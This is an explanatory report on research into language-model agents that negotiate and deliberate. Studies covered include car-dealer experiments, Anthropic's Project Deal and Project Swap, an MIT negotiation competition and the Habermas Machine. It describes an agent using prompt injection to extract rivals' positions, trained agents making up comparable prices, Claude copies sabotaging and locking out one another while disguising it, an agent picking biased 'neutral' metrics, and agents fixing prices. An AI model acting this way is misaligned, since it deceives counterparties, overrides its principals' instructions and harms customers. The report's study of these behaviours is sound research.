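To test whether agents just needed a reminder to ask for something in return, the researchers required both agents to fill in a template before every offer, naming one thing to give, one thing to demand and the resulting package. Among informed agents, the share of talks that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals came no closer to the Pareto frontier. In one exchange, each agent proposed a reasonable trade, but the second proposal undid the first. The buyer offered a larger down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller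 then offered free accessories in return for cutting the allowance to $5,000.

The standard instructions may have encouraged some of this softness. They told both agents that making a deal was important and that any deal above the walk-away value was better than none. The researchers set that value at the worst contract allowed. But the instructions can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen buyers had the same ones and tended to hold back what they thought the seller wanted.

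### A failure to infer or a failure to use?

Li and colleagues attribute agents' failures to poor inference, while *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* attributes them to poor use of accurate information. The two findings are compatible because the experiments tested different steps. Li and colleagues' agents had to infer their partner's priorities from the conversation. The informed car dealers were given their partner's priorities in their instructions, so their high accuracy mostly shows that they paid attention to the list. An ordinary agent has no such list, so it could fail both at inferring its partner's priorities and at using them.

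The car experiment gives some support to Li and colleagues. Giving both sides the list reduced the average distance from the Pareto frontier from 0.084 to 0.053, so missing information had been part of the problem. The information improved the deals for the pair, but the agents who held it didn't use it to gain an advantage for themselves.

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined both steps in the same agents. In its test, TERMS-Bench, an agent bargains over a single price with a scripted partner. The researchers know the script, including the partner's walk-away price, urgency and bargaining style, so they can calculate a near-optimal reference strategy.

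The 13 models tested were Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, GLM-5.1, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus, Kimi K2.6 and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. All except GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95% of the possible deals, but the share of the available gains they won for themselves ranged from 52% for Doubao to 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs about its partner, yet won only 60%.

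Zhang and colleagues ran some agents under three conditions to locate the fault. In the first, the agent had to infer its partner's characteristics. In the second, it received the probabilities that a perfect Bayesian reasoner would have reached from the same evidence. In the third, it received the partner's actual characteristics.

Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities closed only 1% of the gap between its results and the reference strategy's, but giving it the truth about its partner closed the whole gap. For Grok 4.20, the probabilities closed 18% of the gap and the truth closed 82%. GPT-4o-mini still had 98% of its gap even with full information about its partner.

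The stronger models could therefore act on a definite fact but struggled to act on probabilities. This result is more favourable than the one for the car dealers, probably largely because the tasks differ. If price is the only issue, a buyer who knows that the seller will accept $40 can easily decide what to offer. An agent with a list of priorities on ten terms has to turn it into a series of trades, any of which the partner may undo.

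Every model in TERMS-Bench won a smaller share when its partner's messages contained reliable clues to the partner's attitude. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led agents to concede too much and that pressure made their bargaining brittle.

Agents also failed to use what they knew in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), in which five agents negotiated a series of projects while one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini. The honest agents usually identified the saboteur within a few games, but this did not significantly improve their results until the researchers told them how to use their trust estimates, which raised agreement rates by up to 23 percentage points. Advice may have worked better here than in the car experiment because deciding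 whose objections to discount is simpler than planning a sequence of trades.

### Newer models can exploit what they know

The car-dealing models came out in 2025, and several models of late 2026 behave differently. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one task, two copies of the same model traded units of two goods. The researchers told each agent either how its partner ranked the goods or exactly how much its partner valued each one.

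| Model | Share of possible joint gains, knowing the partner's ranking | Knowing the partner's exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

GPT-6 Sol found nearly all the available gains when it knew only how the other agent ranked the goods. Exact values made the joint result worse because each agent could also see how much more it could demand. In one market, two Claude Sonnet 5 agents who knew each other's rankings swapped two units of each good, the best possible trade for the pair. When they knew the exact values, one agent gave up one unit and got two in return. It did better than before, but the pair achieved only 75% of the possible gains.

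Erdogan and colleagues counted counteroffers of this kind, which helped the agent that made them but reduced its partner's gain and the total. In markets where the second agent to speak had the most to gain this way, exact values raised GPT-6 Sol's average number of these counteroffers from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent's gain rose by 11 percentage points of the maximum joint gain, while the first agent's fell by 22.5. This is the reverse of the car sellers' problem, because the agent used its knowledge effectively and its partner lost as a result.

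Knowledge can also make a deal more likely but less fair. When Grok 4.7 agents bargained over a single price with up to six messages, exact information raised their agreement rate from 80% to 100%. But on a scale based on the Nash product, where an even split scores 1, the average balance of their agreements fell from 0.89, equivalent to a two-to-one split, to 0.17, equivalent to one side taking about 95% of the gains.

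Knowing each other's exact values helped agents more when the trade was complicated. With ten goods instead of two, this knowledge improved the joint result for nine of the ten models and made almost no difference for GPT-6 Sol. Conversation could partly replace it. Extending the talks from two messages to twelve raised the joint gains of GPT-5.1 agents by 30.6 percentage points when they knew nothing about each other's values, but by only 2.8 points when they had exact values.

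The researchers also gave exact values to a mediator that proposed deals to maximise the total gain, subject to both agents' acceptance. The results were close to the best possible. In the same markets, agents negotiating directly did better with rankings. For the rail yard, these results favour a confidential arbiter, provided the groups report their scores honestly.

None of this shows that newer models would do well in Li and colleagues' scenarios. With two goods, an agent that knows which one its partner prefers has most of the information it needs to find a good trade. But the 0.7% figure clearly isn't a general rate for language-model agents. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that several negotiated contracts lay on or near the exact frontier in settings where chance played no part.

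### Training agents to bargain

Developers usually train assistants to be open and agreeable, and these habits can harm the person an agent represents. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Acting for a buyer who hoped to pay $209 for an item listed at $275, it opened at $209 and eventually paid the full $275. Across similar negotiations, it revealed the buyer's target price in more than half of its messages.

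The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning, giving higher rewards for better outcomes for the person it represented. The trained buyer opened at $150, rejected $250 and settled at $190. They trained a separate version for each of six tasks, and the average score rose from 0.389 to 0.619. That equals GPT-5.1's average but falls short of GPT-5.5's 0.708.

Hua and colleagues also tested whether reasoning explicitly about the partner would help. They asked the model to write down what its partner wanted, choose a move and predict the response. Without training, this lowered its average score on four tasks from 0.454 to 0.353. Training it on examples of such reasoning by GPT-5.2 raised the score to 0.546, compared with 0.500 for training on GPT-5.2's actions alone.

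Before this training, the model identified its partner's preferences 62% of the time and predicted its partner's next action about 54% of the time. Training improved its predictions of actions by roughly 30 percentage points, but improved its accuracy about preferences much less. Trained versions that predicted actions better also negotiated better, while accuracy about preferences had little connection with results. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the car sellers, who knew what the buyer wanted, may not have worked out how the buyer would respond if they asked for something in return.

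Feedback can encourage similar reasoning. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), agents with ordinary prompts wrote vaguely about feigning disinterest or adding pressure. With feedback, one agent inferred from the seller's moves that the item had probably cost the seller about $400, then calculated how much it would gain from a deal. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a trained 30-billion-parameter model won more than twice as much of the available gains as GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

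An agent may raise its own score entirely by taking value from the other side. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained four of Google's Gemma 4 models as sellers and tested them against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra on contracts with seven to ten terms. Training raised the largest model's score from 0.54 to 0.62. In completed deals, however, the buyer lost 93% as much as the seller gained, so the joint value barely changed. A second version, trained with larger adjustments at each step, gained about as much as the first, but the buyer's loss was only half as large, so the joint value rose slightly.

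The larger trained sellers also learned to name specific terms in their opening message. The untrained 31-billion-parameter model did this in 26% of negotiations, and the second trained version did it in almost all of them. This is consistent with first proposals strongly influencing the result. But Tabacof and Joglekar can't say whether these openings caused the gains, and the model with the largest gains rarely used them.

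In both studies, the reward depended on the trained agent's own result in the deal, so any benefit to the partner was incidental. Hua and colleagues' trained buyers also learned to justify low offers by citing the prices of comparable items. The task gave them no such prices, so they made some of them up.

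## What happens when agents bargain for real people or get conflicting instructions?

In laboratory negotiations, researchers usually write a points sheet for each side, so each agent starts with an exact statement of what it should want. People who send an agent to bargain for them have no such sheet, so the agent has to find out what its own side wants as well as what the other side wants. It may also face an agent that runs on a stronger model or has conflicting instructions.

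### A market in second-hand goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week trial in December 2025 in which 69 of the company's San Francisco employees let its Claude agents buy and sell their belongings.

Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent and gave everyone $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language on the company's chat system. They had no formal bargaining protocol, and they couldn't consult the people they acted for.

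Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of having an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one, and people later met to exchange the goods their agents had traded in it. Agents in that market made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

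Because Anthropic assigned the models at random in the two mixed markets, it could estimate what a better agent was worth.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | Chance of a gap this large if the models were equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Likelihood that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
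| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 37.8% |

The average item sold for about $20, so each price effect equaled 12% to 13% of a typical sale. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. An Opus agent also asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and rival bidders pushed the price up to $65, while a Haiku agent asked $40 and came down to $35. The ruby prices fit the pattern in laboratory tests, where the final price closely followed the first one proposed.

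The price estimates cover only completed deals, so some of the advantage may have come from finding more eager trading partners rather than from haggling better. The person the agent represents benefits equally either way.

Anthropic also reports that Opus agents sold to Haiku agents at an average of $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both agents were Opus. For the same item, a buyer with Haiku paid only $2.45 more. The $5.55 gap between the averages is less reliable because it doesn't adjust for differences between the items.

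The size of the advantage probably depends heavily on the market. Stanford HAI's *The art of the automated negotiation* reports that in tests of retail price negotiations, buyers with weaker agents tended to pay only about 2% more. A second-hand bike has no standard price, which may leave more room for a strong agent to get a better price.

### Why the losers didn't notice

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06, so the people with worse agents showed no sign of thinking they had been treated badly.

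Participants also ranked the bundles of purchases and sales their agents made in the four markets. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. If the models had been equally good, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about a third of the time.

These survey results are weaker evidence than the price results. The price estimates draw on 782 transactions, but only 61 people started the survey and 52 finished it, so it could easily have missed a modest preference for Opus. The fairness ratings are more striking because participants gave them after seeing their results from all four markets. An ordinary customer would see only one result and have nothing to compare it with.

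A fairness survey would therefore be a poor test of whether an agent had served someone well. The price of a single deal doesn't show what a better agent would have obtained, and people on the losing side may have no reason to complain.

### Do aggressive instructions help?

Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, and others asked them to be friendly. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who wanted an aggressive agent.

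Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but the asking prices they named in their interviews were also about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference in sale price shrank to about $1, which could be due to chance. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others, which could also be due to chance. Aggressive instructions had no clear effect on whether an item sold.

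The agents followed at least some of their instructions. One participant asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck, and it did so in every listing and offer. Anthropic acknowledges some tension between its results and a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed.

The way people wrote instructions also had clear effects in a much larger competition, which MIT researchers ran in February 2025 and describe in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). Participants from around the world wrote instructions for negotiating agents. An early version of the paper analyses about 120,000 negotiations between agents instructed by 253 participants, and the final analysis covers more than 180,000.

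Each agent negotiated against every other agent. In one scenario, they bargained over the price of a chair. The other two scenarios, a tenancy and a job offer, had several issues that the parties could trade against one another. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now far out of date. Because they all used the same model, differences in performance came from the instructions.

The researchers used GPT-4.5 to rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 on warmth and dominance, and checked a sample of the ratings by hand. Warmth meant being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant being assertive and focusing on one's own interests. The same instructions could score high on both.

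Warm agents reached agreement more often. In the tenancy and job negotiations, they also earned more points and created more joint value. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warmer agents earned fewer points than colder ones. Dominant agents earned more from each completed deal, but joint value was lower. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an account of the published study, Walsh adds that aggressive agents were more likely to reach an impasse.

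A warm agent can average more points overall than a dominant one while earning fewer per deal. Suppose the warm agent closes 90% of its negotiations at an average of 50 points, and the dominant agent closes 70% at an average of 60. If an impasse is worth nothing, the warm agent averages 45 points per negotiation and the dominant one averages 42. But if each agent has a walk-away value of 40 points, the dominant agent averages 54 and the warm one averages 49.

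The advice to be warm therefore depends on how bad it would be for the negotiation to fail. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may also matter less when power is very unequal, because a party with poor alternatives may keep negotiating no matter how rude the other side is.

Vaccaro and colleagues didn't assign the styles at random. People who wrote warm instructions may also have written clearer ones, so the results don't prove that warmth caused the better outcomes. It's still a plausible cause, because warm agents expressed thanks more often and phrased proposals more tentatively, which could make it easier for a partner to keep talking.

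Warmth may also matter when agents negotiate with people. In a separate part of the competition, 259 people bargained with the agents in 1,550 negotiations. People's ratings of the experience correlated with those given by other agents (r = 0.54, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

These findings are compatible with the weak effect of aggressive instructions in Project Deal. The competition had hundreds of times as many negotiations, so it could detect much smaller effects. Its participants also refined complete sets of instructions over several rounds, whereas Anthropic's employees mentioned a preferred style in a short interview. And an agent in an open market can leave an unpleasant partner and trade with someone else.

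### The winner and the manipulator

Before making any offers, the competition's overall winner followed instructions to work out its goals, the importance of each issue, its acceptable prices and walk-away value, the other side's likely priorities, and a strategy. The instructions also included safeguards to stop other agents from extracting this analysis.

The agent reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations, one of the highest rates in the competition. It ranked in the 99th percentile for creating joint value, the 93rd for claiming value for itself, and the 97th for the impression it left on its partners. One agent's success can't show which part of its instructions mattered. In the laboratory car negotiations, simply requiring agents to plan a trade before each offer had brought no improvement.

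The agent that claimed the most value for itself manipulated other agents through prompt injection, inserting commands into its messages that led them to reveal their bargaining positions. It then used what it had learned to press for better terms. Its partners rated it in the bottom 4% of agents in the competition, which hurt its overall ranking because the score included the impression an agent left.

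The organisers had written that penalty into the rules. In an ordinary one-off sale, a manipulative agent could keep its gains without penalty. The manipulative agent's creator also reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that such techniques may already influence commercial systems.

The tactic undermines any procedure that relies on keeping scores private. If the housing agent could extract the green-space agent's walk-away value, the green-space group would lose its bargaining position without agreeing to disclose anything. A person would probably recognise such a message as improper, but language models learn to follow instructions, and an agent may treat the other side's message as an instruction.

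### Agents that misread their own side

Anthropic followed its market experiment with a more controlled one, *Project Swap* (2026), in which employees at six offices each brought a book to give away. They talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and their agents then traded with one another on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy.

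Each person also ranked ten books, which let Anthropic check how well the agent had understood them. The agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the typical agent got about 27 right instead of 22 or 23. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and perhaps it is.

The agents traded well given what they knew. The market fell short of the best possible result mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented, and less because they traded poorly.

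Better bargaining can't correct an agent's mistaken belief about what its client wants. If an agent wrongly believes that its client prefers history to crime novels, it will trade a good crime novel for a history book and count the swap as a success. A stronger negotiator with the same belief would be more likely to complete the swap.

In Project Deal, for example, one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had understood his tastes well but didn't know that he had no use for a second board. Asking him first would have prevented the purchase, but the agents had no way to ask.

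Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. According to Clubic's French report *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, the experiment involved 201 employees, and half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless, while the other half also had to try to make sure that everyone left with a book.

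*AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish report from Realtid, describes agents scored on a scale from 0 to 1. Ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher than cooperative ones, while agents running on Opus scored 0.12 higher than those running on Haiku. Cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book about twice as often as ruthless ones.

According to Clubic, Anthropic based this score on Claude's ranking of the books for each person. Opus's 0.12 advantage therefore measures how much better it was at getting what the agents thought people wanted. Since those rankings were often wrong, the advantage for the people themselves could have been considerably smaller.

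### Three agents with incompatible orders

A market lets people who want different things trade or walk away. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes another experiment, in which the company gave agents conflicting instructions. It based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in real use.

Anthropic had three copies of the same Claude model each rewrite the same program, which ran on a shared computer, in a different new programming language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. Anthropic let them work for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

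With every model, the agents' work kept disappearing, and they soon inferred that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Although no one had told them to compete, they began to sabotage one another's work while protecting their own, and some disguised what they were doing.

Anthropic sorted the results into four groups:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out of the shared computer.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents gave up.
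- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict, for example by standing down.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going on when the time ran out.

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or were never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left dozens of conflicts unresolved after four hours.

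The 98% figure describes only how the conflicts ended. Mythos 5 agents also began by sabotaging one another, and in some runs one agent had already won by force before it reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic notes that its most capable models could often take forceful action faster. If people depended on the system, the damage done before a truce could matter more than whether the agents reached one.

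The agents that made peace had usually corrected their models of the other agents, realising that the others were following conflicting orders and had no hostile intent. Many then wrote apology notes, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in.

Asking a human makes sense here because only the people who gave the agents their orders had the authority to decide which one to drop, and they presumably hadn't noticed that the orders conflicted.

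In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the question without asking. They agreed to write the program in each language, compare how well the versions performed, and keep the winner. The agent working in the language Rust saw that Rust would probably win. It looked for performance measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour its own side, and reminded itself in its written reasoning not to appear to be "metric shopping". The other two agents accepted their loss and abandoned their orders.

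This was better than sabotage, but the procedure was less fair than it looked. The Rust agent acted as a group in a planning dispute might if it proposed judging the rail-yard plans by "homes delivered per hectare". Choosing that measure largely settles the argument, even though the measure sounds objective. An agent that agrees to an impartial test therefore needs to ask who chose the test, and whether it would have accepted it without knowing who was likely to win.

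The losing agents also had no right to give up the language they had been asked to write the program in. Whoever asked for it may have had a good reason that the agents didn't know, and the contest measured only performance.

Every agent in a run was a copy of the same model, which may have made a truce easier to reach, because three agents that reason in similar ways are likely to find the same solution acceptable. Agents from different companies might take longer to recognise one another's motives, or never do so.

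### From goods and tasks to values

Most of these agents bargained over goods or carried out tasks, which is easier in several ways than settling a disagreement about what matters. Goods have prices, so the parties can use money to even out an unequal trade. Someone who gets a disappointing book can give it away, and the mistake affects nobody else. But if an agent gives up a town's last open site based on a five-minute conversation, every resident has to live with the result.

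Even in the market for used goods, some people had aims that prices couldn't measure. One participant in Project Deal didn't want his colleagues to see him as a haggler and hoped to help others take up new hobbies. If his agent sold something cheaply to an enthusiastic beginner, that would look like a poor result in the price comparison, although it was what he wanted. Another participant's agent offered a free day with her dog. The price gap between Opus and Haiku shows that one agent was better at getting money, which is only part of representing someone well.

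Project Swap came closer to a conflict of values, because its cooperative agents had to weigh other people's results as well as their own client's. Clients did only slightly worse on average, but some received a book that their agent had ranked lower. A client might gladly accept that or might object that nobody had asked, and an agent can't tell which from a list of favourite books.

An agent's accuracy is also harder to check when it represents someone's values. Anthropic could compare an agent's ranking of ten books with its client's own ranking, but a resident may never have considered how many homes would justify shading a playground, and might answer differently after thinking about it. The 61% figure is for a relatively simple question about taste, so an equally short interview is unlikely to give better accuracy on difficult trade-offs.

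Each agent in the programming conflict had an order to use a certain language, but no reason that it could explain or weigh against another. Because the conflict didn't involve clients' values, the experiment can't show whether agents would find common ground between shelter and open space. It does show how readily they can mistake a legitimate disagreement for bad faith. People in planning disputes often suspect their opponents of bad faith too.

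### Norms for agents that negotiate

Judged only by loyalty to its client, the manipulative agent in the competition would have been an excellent representative. Human professions impose other duties as well. A lawyer must pursue a client's interests but may not lie to the other side's lawyer about the facts.

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported in *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* that the company was taking advice from the legal profession on how its agents should negotiate. According to NDTV Profit's summary of the story, two people familiar with the company's thinking described talks with law firms about how lawyers represent clients while respecting fair outcomes. Anthropic declined to comment, so the details rest on these unnamed sources.

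The company is reportedly working on "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. It is considering how often an agent should consult its user, and how far it should trust other agents without becoming steadily more suspicious. The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*, a Russian account of the same story, adds that the company is studying how insistent an agent should be.

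An agent that asks its user about every offer saves them little work, but one that never asks may buy something they already own, such as a snowboard. The experiments suggest that an agent should check with its user before it accepts a deal that depends on a doubtful guess about what the user wants, when it discovers that another agent's instructions conflict with its own, and before it abandons an instruction.

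How much an agent should trust its sources is harder to settle with a simple rule. In one test from Anthropic's August 2026 study, an agent used reports from four sources to make decisions such as choosing a route. One source lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any of them might be unreliable. Because the reports overlapped, the agent could in principle detect the liar by comparing them. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

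Making agents more suspicious in general could create a different problem, because groups of agents already tend to overlook a lone member who has the decisive fact. The programming conflict also began with too much suspicion. A useful norm would have to base trust on evidence, such as whether an agent's earlier statements were accurate.

Another idea is to give each agent a digitally signed document, similar to a power of attorney, that confirms the user's instructions and goals, and the rules the agent must follow. Clubic compares it to the mandate in French civil law, under which a representative may act only within the authority the client has granted, but notes that an AI agent isn't a legal person.

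A signed limit would help with some failures. Stanford HAI describes an agent that bought an iPhone for $900 when its user had hoped to spend $500. If the signed document had set a $500 maximum and the seller's system had checked it, the sale would not have gone through. However, a seller that could read the limit would also learn how much the buyer was willing to pay. The parties would need a way to confirm that an offer was within the agent's authority without revealing the limit.

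In the programming conflict, signed orders would have shown each agent that the others were doing legitimate work, which might have prevented the sabotage, but the agents would still have had to settle which language to use. A document also can't show that an agent has understood its client, since the agent could stay within every written limit and still get the client the wrong book.

To address that second problem, Anthropic's researchers compare AI agents to stockbrokers. American brokers must seek the best available price for their clients and pass licensing exams, Realtid reports. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether an agent understands the person it represents. As in the ranking of ten books, the agent could predict its client's choices, and it would negotiate only if its predictions were accurate enough.

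Certification might set a minimum standard, but it wouldn't make the two sides' agents equally good. In comments reported by NDTV Profit, Vaccaro says agents could reduce inequality by giving skilled representation to people who have never been able to afford it, but existing advantages will grow if the strongest models go mainly to people and organisations with more money. The results of Project Deal make the second possibility more worrying, because people with weaker agents may not realise they need better ones.

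Norms also have to protect people who aren't part of the negotiation. In another of Anthropic's tests, three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices by watching a public board. Each agent served its own business well and reached a friendly agreement with its rivals, but in a real market customers would have paid higher prices.

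For now, the companies that build the agents are writing the rules. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. Baronchelli would prefer to divide governing powers among different institutions, as markets do, and asks whether a person harmed by an outcome many agents produced together could reach someone with the authority to put it right.

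## How is deliberation among many agents organised?

Two agents can bargain with little more than a turn-taking rule, but a larger group needs someone to decide which views are represented, who speaks when, and how the discussion ends.

### The parts of a deliberation

In Flechtner's experiments with language models, five agents discuss one topic for two rounds. The software shuffles the speaking order within each round, and every agent reads the whole transcript before it speaks. The agents fill in a survey before and after the discussion, which ends after the second round whether or not they agree.

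The organiser first has to decide where the agents' positions come from. In most of these runs, all five agents had the same instructions, so any differences in their views came from the models. For a smaller pilot, Flechtner sorted the survey answers of real citizens' assembly members into five groups and gave each agent a description of one group's values. The descriptions left out the group's preferred policies, so each agent had to work out its own. In the rail yard example, an agent might be told that it cares about shelter and about sunlight in the playground, but not that it should back the low-rise plan.

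The order of speaking matters because the first proposal can anchor the rest, as it did in the car negotiations. Shuffling the order spreads that advantage among the agents, and having everyone write at the same time removes it. A moderator can draft proposals or summarise the discussion, which helps a large group but gives the moderator influence over the result.

The organiser needs a measure of agreement to see whether a discussion is making progress. The simplest one counts how many agents back the same plan, but it can't distinguish a group that has reasoned together from one whose members have given in. Flechtner uses the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed to measure meta-consensus in citizens' assemblies. Each participant rates a list of considerations and ranks the policies. For each pair of participants, the index compares the correlation between their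 ratings with the correlation between their rankings. The score is 1 minus twice the average difference between the two correlations.

Suppose the housing and green-space agents rank the four plans in opposite orders, a correlation of −1, and their ratings of the considerations correlate at −0.8. The two correlations differ by 0.2, so the index is 0.6. The agents disagree about almost everything, but their disagreement about the plans follows from their disagreement about which considerations matter.

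Now suppose the green-space agent moves the mid-rise to the top of its ranking just to end the argument. The correlation between the rankings rises to −0.4, but the agents' ratings of the considerations haven't changed, so the index falls to 0.2. If the discussion had also raised the correlation between those ratings to −0.4, the index would have risen to 1.

The organiser also needs a stopping rule. A fixed number of rounds limits computation and is predictable, but may cut off a useful discussion. Continuing until everyone agrees puts pressure on holdouts. If disagreement remains, the group can vote, publish a minority view or pass the decision to someone else. It can also treat the disagreement as the result. Pol.is, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements, maps the clusters of opinion instead of producing a single conclusion.

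### The Habermas Machine

Much of the later work on AI deliberation builds on a system from Google DeepMind that mediates between people. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, call it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Groups of about five people in the UK used it to discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

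1. Each person privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model, called a reward model, predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The people rank a few of these winning statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
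6. Each person privately writes a critique of that statement. The machine uses the critiques to draft new statements, and the selection process runs again.
7. Each person chooses between the first winning statement and the revised one.

The machine therefore runs a simulated election before the real one. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), it draws 16 drafts for each simulated election and keeps only the winner, repeating this until it has four statements to show the group. It chooses among complete drafts, unlike the mediator in Klein's simulations, which changed a single draft clause by clause.

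Both elections use the Schulze rule, which compares drafts two at a time. Suppose three of five residents want a mid-rise and two want mostly park, and the machine writes three nearly identical mid-rise drafts and one park draft. If each resident voted only for a favourite, the three mid-rise supporters might each pick a different draft, and the park draft would win with two votes. When drafts are compared in pairs, every mid-rise draft beats the park draft by three votes to two, so one of them wins. If the comparisons run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the rule roughly disregards the narrowest win.

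The participants never talk to one another. This protects them from social pressure, but it also prevents them from questioning each other or building trust.

### What the experiments with people found

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups and chose one member of each at random to write group statements. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus if the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time.

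That is a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, although people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Its speed advantage is much clearer, because it wrote a statement in seconds and the human mediators needed several minutes.

The critiques improved the statements. In three sets of experiments, participants chose the revised version over the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. People might prefer a statement just because they had put more work into it, so another 245 people wrote critiques and then compared statements generated with and without those critiques. The groups ranked the statements generated with the critiques higher.

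People's views also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement within a group as the difference between the percentages of members on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. In the first set of experiments, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Participants usually noticed no change, and reported moving towards the group's opinion in only 30% of rounds.

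In another experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and agreement within their groups didn't change. This suggests that the group statements increased agreement in a way that reading other people's views did not. The effect may not depend on AI, though, because views converged similarly in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement.

The researchers also checked whether the statements favoured the majority. They used software that turns text into numbers to place each text on a scale between the two sides of a question. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share, and 0.36 in the revised ones, exceeding it. Even so, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with a disagreement, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

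Finally, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population used the machine in three weekly sessions. They discussed nine questions, and the researchers found some evidence of a shared shift in opinion on five of them. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit did not change. The sessions did not include the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies usually hear, and the machine can't check facts, so a group that shared a false belief could have produced a popular statement based on it.

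### What later studies disputed

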